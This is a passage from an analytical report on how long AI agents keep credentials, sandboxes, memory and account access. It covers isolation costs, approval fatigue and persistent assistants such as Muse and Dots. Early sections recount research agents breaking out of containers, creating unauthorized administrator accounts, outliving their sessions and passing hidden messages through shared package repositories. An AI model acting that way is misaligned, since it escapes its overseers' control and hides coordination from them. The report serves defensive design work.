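An automated alert on July 19 finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. In the first hours of July 20, its responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Each of these should have failed one of the five tests, because the containers had no legitimate owner, the messages were unapproved changes to shared storage, and no open job explained the accounts.

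Regular checks could have found some of this sooner. In the earlier compromise, agents created two administrator accounts on June 26. OpenAI found evidence of an unauthorized account nine days later, on July 5, while investigating the outage. A daily check of accounts against open jobs would probably have found both by June 27.

The shop should decide in advance what a failed test will block, because a report of a failure is useful only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes an alert on June 27 that responders traced to agents using a message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A different team had seen message-board activity a month earlier. A sensible rule would be to bar new jobs from any shared service that has failed the new-agent test.

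Leftover processes are harder to interpret. Wijk and colleagues found one case in which an agent started a background program that posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. They think the agent was probably still running and part of its transcript was missing, but the sandbox may have kept running after the agent stopped. A list of running processes and the job that owned each one would have settled the question.

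### An unusual model with days to work

The incident is a weak test of short-lived agents, because many of the agents involved ran for longer. Some had budgets large enough to run for several days, which gave them time to explore the package service, find one another and divide up the work. Hugging Face was looking from outside and did not yet know how the runs worked when it described the intruder as "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". An agent that stopped after twenty minutes would have had less opportunity, though it could still have left a note for the next one.

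In OpenAI's figures, the longer a model could work on an ExploitGym task, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board. Models were also more likely to do this on harder tasks, so a limit on effort might help most where a task may be impossible. These are correlations, and OpenAI did not vary the time limits to test them.

About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unusual internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and never intended to release. They also ran without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Most of the agents launched that week never joined the board.

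The incident was not a one-off. The other 5 percent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, though here it had fewer safeguards. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

The incident clearly shows that separate sandboxes are not always enough, since the agents needed only one shared writable location. It cannot be used to estimate how much expiry and teardown reduce accumulation, because OpenAI did not vary them while holding everything else fixed.

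### OpenAI's changes to isolation and access

OpenAI's first response, on July 20, was to block research sandboxes from reaching the package service. It later removed the service from that environment. It also required every research job there to run in a microVM and initially denied all of them outgoing network access.

The longer plan, which OpenAI published in August, assumes that an agent may compromise any single sandbox, service or machine. The parts that concern isolation and access include:

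- **Network access.** Research jobs can reach only a short list of approved destinations. High-risk jobs have no internet connection, direct or indirect, and can use only a service that supplies stored copies of web pages when a task needs them.
- **Separate barriers.** High-risk code runs in virtual machines. One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox and an independent set surrounds the whole group of machines, so that a failure of one should not open the other.
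- **Fixed boundaries.** A job, or a service that an agent has taken over, cannot change its own network limits or open new connections.
- **Shared services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any service that sandboxes can still reach.
- **Rapid shutdown.** Responders will be able to stop evaluations across the company by type of job, type of agent or task.

Restricting shared services addresses the cause of the message board most directly. Soon after the incident, the technology news site The Stack had argued that the weak point was the package service, not the sandboxes, which OpenAI had worked hard to strengthen. It quoted Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI, who thought that agents did not need access to such a service at all and could instead ask a person or another agent for a package, then collect it from a read-only location. That would let agents install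 software without leaving messages for one another, just as read-only memory lets them use notes without changing them.

The Stack's argument is mostly right, but OpenAI later reported that some agents also broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine, so the sandboxes needed improving as well. This is a reason to use independent barriers, since a read-only package store would not stop an agent that could escape and write somewhere else.

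Rapid shutdown would let OpenAI stop agents deliberately, rather than by accident as on July 12. It would be most useful if responders could freeze the shared storage at the same time. Otherwise, new agents could read what the stopped ones had left, as agents did on July 19. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

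The plan mostly covers separating and monitoring agents, with little on expiry. It sets no maximum lifetime for credentials and no schedule for clearing shared storage between evaluations. It does include automated programs that regularly test whether the controls still work, and OpenAI could add something like the five tests to them.

OpenAI has since had its strongest models try to break out of its new offline training and evaluation environments, a large effort described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026). The findings include communication across isolated tasks, escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. The tests were designed to find weaknesses, but the results suggest that keeping agents from passing messages is still difficult, even for a company trying hard to prevent it.

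*OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring its models in all internal uses that involved tools, and that isolated environments alone had not been enough to contain highly capable models. For a smaller team like the shop's, with fewer shared services and no models in training, the easiest protection is probably to make those services read-only wherever it can and run the new-agent test on the rest.

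## What short lifetimes cost in speed, reliability and attention

Short lifetimes mean that every time an agent runs, a fresh sandbox takes time to start, a new token has to come from an issuer that may be down, and a request for permission may interrupt a person. Start-up times have fallen a great deal in 2026, but recent studies of approval requests suggest that the demand on people's attention is harder to reduce.

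### Starting a sandbox and rebuilding the work

Most of the delay in starting a sandbox comes from the software the agent needs. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that used three common Python packages. On a machine with no stored copy of the image, the container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, and 15.0 of those seconds were spent downloading and unpacking the packages.

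They then started 1,535 fresh sandboxes for data-science programs, on a server with 96 processor cores, and compared four ways of supplying the packages.

| How the sandbox gets its packages | Total start-up time | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Installs them each time | 7.31 hours | 17.1 seconds |
| Loads them from one large shared image | 2.07 hours | 4.9 seconds |
| Restores a snapshot made for that exact set | 0.98 hours | 2.3 seconds |
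| Restores the most suitable of 33 shared snapshots (Readie) | 0.33 hours | 0.8 seconds |

Each snapshot is a copy of a sandbox's memory, taken after the packages have loaded but before any agent has used the sandbox, so a sandbox restored from the snapshot still starts clean. The exact snapshots were slower than the shared ones because they took up 279 GB and the server, with a limit of 15 GB, had to fetch most of them from remote storage.

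A team can't predict every package an agent will need. In 30.8 percent of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent needed new packages after its first turn. If each step starts in a fresh sandbox, an unusual package may have to load again every time.

Start-up time matters most when the program itself is short. On a set of quick questions about data files, the whole run was 13 times as fast with Readie as with the benchmark's own sandbox. On two sets with longer programs, it was only 1.2 times as fast.

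An agent's working state is harder to supply than packages, because no other sandbox has it. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how long coding agents took to return to an earlier point in their work, also on a 96-core server. Repeating the earlier actions in a restarted agent took 14.2 seconds on average. E2B and CubeSandbox, which save whole virtual machines, took 0.42 and 0.64 seconds. Their system, DeltaBox, took 1.86 milliseconds, because it records only what has changed and keeps a copy of the running program ready in memory.

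But restoring everything also restores anything an intruder left behind. Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for agents that try several approaches and undo the bad ones, not for security resets.

### Paying for sandboxes that wait

Leaving a sandbox running while the agent waits for its model avoids restarting it, but can be expensive. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three OpenAI models at maximum effort on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Processors and memory for the sandboxes made up 16.4 percent of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5 percent with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2 percent with GPT-6 Luna. The share is likely to grow as models get cheaper, since the price of renting processors has hardly changed.

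Much of that money pays for unused capacity. When Li and colleagues reserved each sandbox's full allowance of processors and memory for scientific tasks, the host, a 64-core Amazon server with 128 GB of memory, used only 23 percent of its processor capacity on average over six hours.

TideSand lets many sandboxes share one host by watching the messages between each agent and its model. When a model's reply contains a demanding command, TideSand holds the reply until the host has enough free capacity. To the agent, the delay looks like a slow model. If memory runs short, TideSand moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk and brings it back before their next command. In a sudden overload, it can stop a few commands, restore their sandboxes from checkpoints and rerun the commands later.

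Across six combinations of model and benchmark, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as full reservation, with similar timing for each command. Timing matters when an agent's job is to make a program faster. On such tasks, simply overcrowding the host changed final scores by an average of 77 percent, compared with 4 percent under TideSand.

*TenonAgent* discarded idle sandboxes to save memory. Moving their memory to disk makes them cheaper to keep, which weakens the financial case for discarding them. The security case remains, because the sandboxes still exist and teardown has to clear the disk too.

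### When a token expires halfway through a job

Suppose the shop asks an agent to move 300,000 customer records to a new mailing system. The work takes three hours, but the token lasts one hour. After about 100,000 records, the token expires and the mailing system starts refusing requests. If the harness restarts the job from the beginning with a new token, that token will also expire at around record 100,000, and the job will never finish.

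If the harness saves a checkpoint after every 1,000 records, a restart repeats at most 36 seconds of work. The harness can avoid most restarts by renewing the token before it expires, provided that it first checks that the job is still open.

The harness should handle all this without involving the model. If the model receives only a refusal, it has to guess the cause. It may wait for the service to recover, as one of OpenAI's agents did in July, or look for a broader token, which would defeat the purpose of the short lifetime.

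Restarting from a checkpoint also repeats whatever the agent did after that checkpoint. This is harmless if the operations are repeat-safe, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Writing the same customer record again is repeat-safe, but sending a welcome email is not, because the customer gets a second copy.

### Retrying a payment

The danger is clearest with payments. An agent sends a $40 refund, the payment service accepts it, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again without checking whether the refund went through, the customer may get $80.

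The usual protection is an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so the service can recognize a repeat and ignore it. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents can bypass this protection. Ordinary software retries the same request, but an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan. It might split the refund in two or switch to another payment tool, and the new request would not carry the old identifier.

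The harness could attach the identifier to the refund the user asked for, before the model decides how to send it. This still fails if the agent switches to a different company's service, which has no record of the first attempt. The safe course is for the agent to check with the first service what happened before trying anything else. Until that service responds, Zhou and Zhang would have the agent's records show a payment that may already have gone through, so that nobody spends the same allowance again.

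Short lifetimes can make it harder for an agent to check whether a refund went through. If the agent's only permission expires while a refund request is timing out, the agent can't send a second refund, but it can't look up the first one either. The shop could issue a separate permission to read the refund's status and let it last a day longer than the permission to pay.

### When the issuer is down

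An agent with a 90-day key has to renew it with the issuer four times a year, while an agent with five-minute tokens has to renew twelve times an hour. With such short lifetimes, an issuer fault that would have gone unnoticed under 90-day keys can stop every agent in the company.

Replacing credentials can itself cause an outage. In March 2021, an automated process that removes old signing keys from Microsoft's identity service, then called Azure Active Directory, deleted a key that Microsoft later said should have been kept longer than usual. Applications stopped trusting tokens signed with that key, and people lost access to Teams, Office and other services for hours. Longer-lived tokens would not have helped, because tokens already in use stopped working.

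Longer token lifetimes help agents keep working when the issuer is unreachable. If the issuer is down for 30 minutes and each harness renews its token at the last moment, every agent with five-minute tokens will stop, as will about half of those with 60-minute tokens. If the harness instead renews each 60-minute token when half its life remains, every agent starts the outage with at least 30 minutes left, and none has to stop. Renewing five-minute tokens at the halfway point guarantees only two and a half minutes.

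A team that uses very short tokens therefore needs a more reliable issuer, usually with a second copy running elsewhere. It should also decide in advance which jobs can pause. A refund investigation can wait half an hour, but an agent that is paused while moving a live website between servers might leave the site broken.

### How people answer frequent requests

The strongest evidence on attention comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

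The testers worked in a supplied environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace these requests with an automatic check. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because the stakes were low throughout.

Real users behave similarly. Anthropic says they approve 97 percent of permission requests in Claude Code. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62 percent of users have at some point turned the checks off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

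Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Just under half of the 107 said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

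Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most of an agent's code, 61 percent still often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look than those who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

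This inattention has contributed to real damage. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

### Do short permissions train people to say yes?

These findings support a serious objection to very short permissions. If a person has to renew a permission every minute, they will soon approve any renewal. The system would look strict, but the agent would in practice have standing access, and the person would still have to keep approving renewals.

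If people spotted unneeded renewals only 13.6 percent of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's testers spotted dangerous commands, a one-hour grant would last about seven hours on average under the renewal formula. At the 5 percent rate seen late in a session, it would last an average of 20 hours.

Software can renew routine permissions while a task is open and leave other decisions to people. Even a one-minute token can then be renewed without interrupting anyone. This approach works for renewals but is less convincing for new permissions, because someone has to decide which ones count as routine.

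Users may not be the best people to decide it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

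The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably shorter. People who reviewed every action blocked about 60 percent of the excessive ones, while people with rules blocked only about 40 percent. The people with rules had set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause fatigue, so the test probably overstates how well people do when they review every action.

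Narrower rules may work better. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make requests go away. When a tool offered them limits, such as allowing email only to one company's addresses, they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often.

An automatic check can also replace most requests. Anthropic's check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, and its success rate did not fall as sessions went on. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns decisions to the user. But those commands were clearly dangerous. Yang and colleagues found that such checkers are much less reliable when nobody has stated the limits.

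A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) suggests that reducing the number of approval requests helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The simulation assumes that each request makes the next approval more likely. Users seem more willing to refuse a whole plan than an individual request. Anthropic reports that they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual requests, though many of the rejected plans may be unsuitable rather than unsafe. Asking a person once to approve a plan and its limits, then having software renew permissions within them, looks like a better use of attention than asking every minute.

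### One eight-hour task under three designs

The costs are easier to compare on a single hypothetical job. An agent works for eight hours and takes 480 steps, one a minute, with commands running for a quarter of that time. The issuer fails to answer one request in 1,000, and the standing session's token lasts exactly eight hours. The start-up times are the averages measured for Readie and for installing packages. Each approval takes 7.9 seconds, the average when Yan's participants approved every action.

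| | One standing session | Hourly renewal | Fresh sandbox and grant for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up time with shared snapshots | 1 second | 1 second | 6 minutes |
| Start-up time if packages are installed | 17 seconds | 17 seconds | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Time that sandboxes are running | 8 hours | 8 hours | 2.1 to 4.3 hours |
| Requests to the issuer | 1 | 8 | 480 |
| Chance that at least one request fails | 0.1% | 0.8% | 38% |
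| A person's time, if a person approves each grant | 8 seconds | 1 minute | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| Average time left on a stolen token | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 30 seconds |

Hourly renewal is well worth it on these figures, because it cuts the time left on a stolen token by seven eighths and takes at most a minute of somebody's attention.

The time that the last design adds to the job depends almost entirely on how the team builds it. With shared snapshots and automatic grants, it adds about six minutes, or a little over 1 percent. With packages installed at every step and a person approving every grant, it adds three hours and 20 minutes, even if the person answers immediately. If each request went unnoticed for one minute, the waiting alone would double the length of the job.

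The harness can retry a failed token request because asking for a token twice does no harm, unlike sending a refund twice. If failures were independent, one retry would reduce the 38 percent chance of a failed request to about 0.05 percent, but during an outage the retry would fail too.

The table leaves out the work of rebuilding the agent's working state, which could be the largest overhead. If the agent had to repeat every earlier step in each new sandbox, it would repeat almost 115,000 steps by the end of the day. The last design is practical only if each step can resume from a few saved files.

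A team can also keep one sandbox for the whole task and issue a new grant for each step. Stolen tokens still expire within 30 seconds and the team avoids repeated start-ups, but an intruder who gets into the sandbox can stay there until the task ends.

Tasks lose little from short lifetimes when they use common software, keep their results in files and consist of steps that are safe to repeat. Examples include translating a batch of product pages and investigating a failed refund. The losses are much greater for a debugging session that depends on a running program, or for work on a website that requires a new login each time. An unattended overnight job also loses time if it needs a person's approval, because one unanswered request can leave the agent idle until morning.

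## Whether demand for persistent assistants will weaken the limits

A developer can accept a slower overnight job in exchange for extra security. The makers of personal assistants have less reason to, because they compete to sell something that remembers its users, runs all day and rarely interrupts them. Demand for such products will probably weaken limits on memory and login sessions more than limits on token lifetimes. Users notice at once when an assistant forgets them or asks them to log in again, but software can renew a five-minute token without anybody noticing.

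### Assistants with no last task

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026, and on December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported that month that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. Meta had released a rival assistant, Muse, on September 8. By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, CNA reported, citing Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

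Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps working after the user closes the app. It remembers details the user mentioned only once and uses them to make unprompted suggestions.

Persistent assistants fit poorly with just-in-time access, which depends on tasks that begin and end. A request to book a flight ends when the ticket is bought, but a request to watch for cheaper flights stays open until someone cancels it. To make unprompted suggestions, an assistant needs access before the user has given it a task. An assistant could therefore follow the principle of least privilege exactly and still need daily access to its user's mailbox for years.

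Muse's users choose which services it can reach and what it can do there, such as whether it can only read their mail or also send it. They can disconnect a service at any time and tell Muse to "forget" specific things. Meta gives no date when a connection or memory expires by itself, but Muse can pay through a digital wallet that creates a new, single-use card number for each purchase.

OpenAI's rules for apps connected to ChatGPT, which are not specific to Dots, also rely on the user to end access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing an app's permission does not disconnect the app or revoke access the user has already granted. To stop future access, the user has to disconnect the app's account in the settings. Memory has separate controls. If memory is on, OpenAI says ChatGPT may create new memories from connected information, although some sensitive sources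 block this.

Disconnecting a bank account from ChatGPT may leave some financial information stored. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI deletes the synced data after a user disconnects the account. But the user may also have saved "financial memories" for later conversations, which they can view and delete on a separate page.

Assistants have also been gaining access to more of users' data. Notebookcheck reports that on August 28 OpenAI began letting paying users connect several Google accounts at once, so one conversation can search several inboxes. Nine days after launching Muse, Meta released a Mac version that can use local files, messages, notes and the calendar if the user agrees. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) treats it as an open question whether ordinary consumers will grant an agent more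 and more access.

Time limits could greatly reduce the number of accounts an assistant can reach, even if users renew most connections. Someone who connects one new account a month and never disconnects any will have 60 connections after five years. If each connection ended after 90 days unless the user confirmed it, and users confirmed 80 percent of the time, a connection would last 450 days on average and the user would have about 15. People would probably confirm the services they use and drop those they had forgotten, so the remaining 15 would be more useful than a random selection.

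### The Muse flaw of September 2026

On September 21 the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware already running on a Mac could take over Muse. macOS normally stops one app from reading another app's files and saved logins, which limits what ordinary malware can reach. An attacker who controlled Muse, however, could do everything the user had allowed Muse to do, as The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) explains.

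Wardle also captured a token that controlled his Muse account from any device signed in to it. He used it to make Muse on his iPhone report the phone's exact location, search for nearby Bluetooth devices and list the smart-home commands it could send. An attacker could also have read the account's chat history.

An attacker could not use the flaw alone to break into a Mac, and in Wardle's tests Muse drafted messages but did not send them by itself. The flaw also did not defeat the protections around Muse's cloud machine, where a broker keeps the credentials away from the agent. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, reports that Meta fixed the app within a day.

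A shorter-lived token would have stopped a thief who copied it and left, but it would have done less against malware that stayed on the Mac and could have captured the next token too. In both cases, the damage depended on how many services the user had connected to Muse and never disconnected. If those connections had ended when the user stopped needing them, the attacker would have found fewer.

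Columbus also found that an employee can install Muse and connect it to company systems with an API key, a credential that lets software use a service directly. Many companies look for connected apps by checking which ones their staff have approved through OAuth, and a key supplied this way doesn't appear in those records. A company can't set an end date for access it doesn't know about, so it has to look for these keys in the records of the services that issued them.

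Researchers soon found other flaws. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) describes one that could have let an attacker into a user's dedicated virtual machine. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, November 2026) reports a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a user's conversations. Patches and stronger warnings are sensible, but they don't change how long the assistant keeps its access to connected accounts.

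### A seller's case for sandboxes that last

Companies that rent out sandboxes have begun to sell persistence too. In *Code And Let Live* (January 2026), Kurt Mackey of the cloud company Fly.io writes that "ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete". Fly.io had sold disposable sandboxes for years. Its new product, Sprites, is a virtual machine that starts in a second or two, stops charging when idle and keeps its files until the customer deletes the machine. Mackey acknowledges that he is promoting a product but says this doesn't make him wrong.

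Mackey is partly right. An agent in a new sandbox may have to reinstall a project's packages before every change. He says some teams set up databases and storage outside the sandbox because files the agent writes inside it may not last. He also describes an agent that builds an application, watches its error logs while people use it and fixes what goes wrong. This is much easier if the sandbox survives after the agent finishes the code. He has run a small program for managing his children's devices on a Sprite for a month and sees no reason ever to stop it.

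Shared snapshots can prepare a fresh sandbox in under a second on average, which weakens the case for keeping one just to preserve installed packages. The case for keeping one to run an application is stronger, because a live application needs a machine that stays up. But that machine need not be shared with an agent that has permission to change the application. A team could keep the application running, give the agent read-only access to the logs, and start a new sandbox whenever there is something to fix.

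Mackey's complaint about outside storage should also worry supporters of disposable sandboxes, because work can carry over through that storage, as it did in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

A persistent machine may keep logins as well as files. Simon Willison, a programmer who described Sprites at their launch, notes that the coding agent Claude Code signs users in to their existing Anthropic account the first time they run it. Later sessions use the same machine, so an intruder there might find that login still working.

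Even so, the feature that makes Sprites convenient could also make resets easy. A Sprite can return to a saved copy in about one second. A team could install its packages, save a copy before any agent has used the machine, and restore that copy before each task. Developers would keep their setup, and anything the previous agent left on the disk would disappear.

Other sellers offer sandboxes that customers can resume. TanStack, which makes tools for web developers, lists such options from Docker, Daytona and Vercel alongside Sprites, and AWS has a shared one that lasts up to fourteen days. Persistence is now easy to buy, though we can't tell from a list of products how many teams leave it on.

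### How web certificates went from years to 47 days

Web certificates are the best precedent for limits that stay in force. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real website. The issuer first checks that the applicant controls the site's domain name. Someone who steals the site's private key may be able to impersonate the site until the certificate expires, because browsers don't reliably check for revoked certificates.

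For about fourteen years the industry has been cutting the maximum lifetime:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before July 2012 | No common limit, and some lasted eight years or more |
| July 2012 | 60 months |
| April 2015 | 39 months |
| March 2018 | 825 days |
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days |

Issuers and browser makers usually agree on limits to certificate lifetimes in the CA/Browser Forum. In 2019 the browser makers voted to cut the maximum to 398 days, but the proposal failed because most issuers voted against it. Apple announced in February 2020 that Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer than that. Few websites would accept a security warning on every iPhone, so the issuers had to comply, and other browser makers adopted the same limit. In April 2025 the forum approved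 Apple's proposal to reduce the maximum gradually to 47 days, with no votes against.

Automation helps explain why the issuers stopped resisting. A company with 1,000 certificates makes about 920 renewals a year if each lasts 398 days, but about 7,800 if each lasts 47 days. Few companies would do that by hand. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer, had been giving away 90-day certificates since 2015, along with a standard way for software to renew them. A program on the website's server proves it controls the domain, fetches a new certificate and installs it. Let's Encrypt now also offers certificates that last about six days.

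These renewals include a check that can fail, and agents' renewals often have no such check. An issuer can reuse an earlier proof of domain control only for a limited time, which will fall to ten days by 2029. Someone who sold a domain a month earlier will then be unable to renew its certificate.

### Where the comparison fails

No single company can limit how long agents keep their access the way Apple can limit how long website certificates last. A website needs its certificate to work in a few major browsers, so any one of their makers can impose a limit on the whole web. An assistant connects to hundreds of services, and each decides how long its own tokens last. Google and Microsoft could shorten agents' access to many mailboxes, but they also sell assistants that benefit from long access.

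A service can ban agents. According to Axios, the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Such bans keep some agents out but do not shorten the access of agents that a service allows.

In 2018, after Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of people through a Facebook app, Facebook (now Meta) said it would cut off outside apps that a person had not used for three months. A similar rule for assistants would end many forgotten connections. But an assistant that checks a mailbox every morning would stay connected even if its owner had stopped reading the results, unless the rule counted only the owner's activity.

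Renewing an agent's access also requires a check that is harder to automate. A program can test whether a server controls a domain, but only users know whether they still want an assistant to read their mail. Asking them makes the renewal visible and annoying, but if the company doesn't ask, the token renews for as long as the account exists.

Bank connections are a closer precedent, because customers had to take part in each renewal. Under EU payment rules that took effect in September 2019, people who used an app to view their bank accounts generally had to log in with the bank again every 90 days. Companies complained that the repeated logins drove customers away. Since July 2023 the EU interval has been 180 days. In 2022 the UK's financial regulator replaced the bank login with a simpler confirmation in the app, still every 90 days.

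Regulators loosened the bank limit, but customers in the EU still have to renew access twice a year or lose it. Two precedents are too few to settle the matter, but they are consistent with the idea that limits last best when software handles renewal. They also suggest that a binding rule can preserve some expiry even when customers find it inconvenient.

### What standards recommend and what laws require

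Most official pressure for limits on agents is advisory. *Back to the Future* (Fisher and Galluzzo, 2026), published in August by NIST, the US standards agency, argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) in October. Both are blog posts, so neither can require a company to make credentials expire.

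OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. The list includes abuse of agents' identities and privileges, and corruption of their memory. OWASP recommends short-lived credentials limited to one task, clearing an agent's state between tasks, and letting unverified memories expire. These measures cover most of the practices in designed impermanence, but following the list is voluntary.

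Cybersecurity agencies in the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand also recommended short-lived credentials in their joint 2026 guidance on adopting agents. Such documents can still have some force, because large customers and insurers may write them into contracts. A bank that buys an agent service can insist on expiry even if no law requires it, but individual users of Muse or Dots don't have that bargaining power.

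Binding requirements exist mainly in rules that governments wrote for other purposes:

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open for agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU payment rules | Customers must periodically log in with their bank again, generally every 180 days, for an app to keep viewing their accounts | Mail, files and most other accounts |
| EU data protection law | Organizations may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires | The number of days, and what counts as the purpose of an assistant's memory |
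| NIST's digital identity guidelines, for US federal agencies | Online services must set a maximum length for a person's login session | Agents' own credentials, and access that continues after the person's session ends |

Data protection law probably matters most for memory. A company can hardly justify keeping details of a trip forever if it collected them only to book the trip. But it could argue that the purpose of an assistant's memory is to help the user for as long as the account exists, and a regulator or court might accept that.

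The NIST guidelines also loosened a limit that visibly interrupts people. For the middle of three security levels, the 2017 edition required people to log in again at least every 12 hours. The 2025 edition still requires a fixed maximum but only recommends that it be no longer than 24 hours. There may be good security reasons for the change, since frequent logins can encourage careless habits.

### A forecast for each layer

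Some products already combine short-lived tokens with long-lasting access. Auth0, an identity company, sells a service that stores an agent's refresh tokens and uses them to issue narrow access tokens on demand. A stolen access token soon expires, but the connection to the user's account stays in place.

If this pattern continues, each layer will probably change in its own way:

| Layer | What the user notices if it ends early | Likely direction |
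|---|---|---|
| Access tokens | Usually nothing, because software renews them | Shorter |
| Payment credentials | Little, because each purchase has a clear end | Limited to one purchase |
| Connected accounts | A new login for each service | More accounts, connected for longer |
| Memory | The assistant forgets preferences and earlier work | Longer, with some pruning |
| Running time | Monitoring and background jobs stop | Longer |
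| Sandboxes | Delays or missing files, unless a snapshot replaces them | Longer for personal assistants, mixed for coding agents |

The forecast for access tokens is the most likely to hold, because companies can shorten token lifetimes without losing customers, and doing so gives some protection against theft. The forecast for connected accounts is also fairly likely to hold, because people rarely have a reason to open a settings page and disconnect something that works. That could change if a large mail provider or a regulator steps in.

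Memory is harder to predict. Old notes can make an agent worse, so companies may prune them simply to improve their products, as GitHub already does. They will probably keep a user's personal preferences longer than facts about a project, since users expect an assistant to know what they like.

Sandboxes could become more disposable or more persistent, since faster snapshots make them easier to discard and cheap storage makes them easier to keep. Disposable sandboxes suit coding work, which often has an obvious end and produces files that a team can save. An assistant that watches for events all day needs something to keep running, although that could be a small scheduler that starts a clean sandbox when an event arrives.

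A serious theft from a popular assistant might lead companies to restrict access to connected accounts, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal led Facebook to restrict apps' access to user data. Companies might equally leave connections open and add isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's plan after the July incident mostly took that second approach, though it concerned research systems, not a consumer product.

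### Signs of erosion

Token lifetimes are a poor measure of whether limits are weakening, because they can get shorter while access becomes permanent. A mail provider could learn much more by checking how many of the assistants connected in a given month still have access a year later. If 95 of every 100 do, expiry is ending very little access. This method also works while a product is growing quickly, when new users would lower the average age of connections.

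The provider would need to know how many of those connections people still want. It could count the ones whose owners have not used the assistant for 30 days, without treating background activity as use. Growth in that number would be the clearest warning that the limits are weakening, because access that people have forgotten is residual authority, whereas long access that they use every day reflects demand for persistence.

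Companies that issue tokens could report how often they refuse a renewal, and why. A refusal rate close to zero would suggest that nothing is checking whether the task is still open. Some refusals come from faults or changed passwords, so the useful figure is the share attributed to a closed task or an absent user.

Changes to defaults deserve attention because most customers keep the default settings. Good evidence that the limits are weakening would be several large providers lengthening or removing limits such as AWS's eight hours for a microVM and GitHub's 28 days for an unused memory within a year or two. The launch of an optional persistent sandbox is weaker evidence, because customers may use it only for work that needs it.

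The popularity of Muse and Dots is little evidence by itself that demand will weaken the limits. Ten million users with two read-only connections each would pose a smaller problem than one million who had each connected twenty accounts with permission to send and buy. If Meta or OpenAI began disconnecting unused accounts by default, or if Google required people to confirm each year that they still wanted an assistant to have access to their mailbox, that would be evidence against such weakening.
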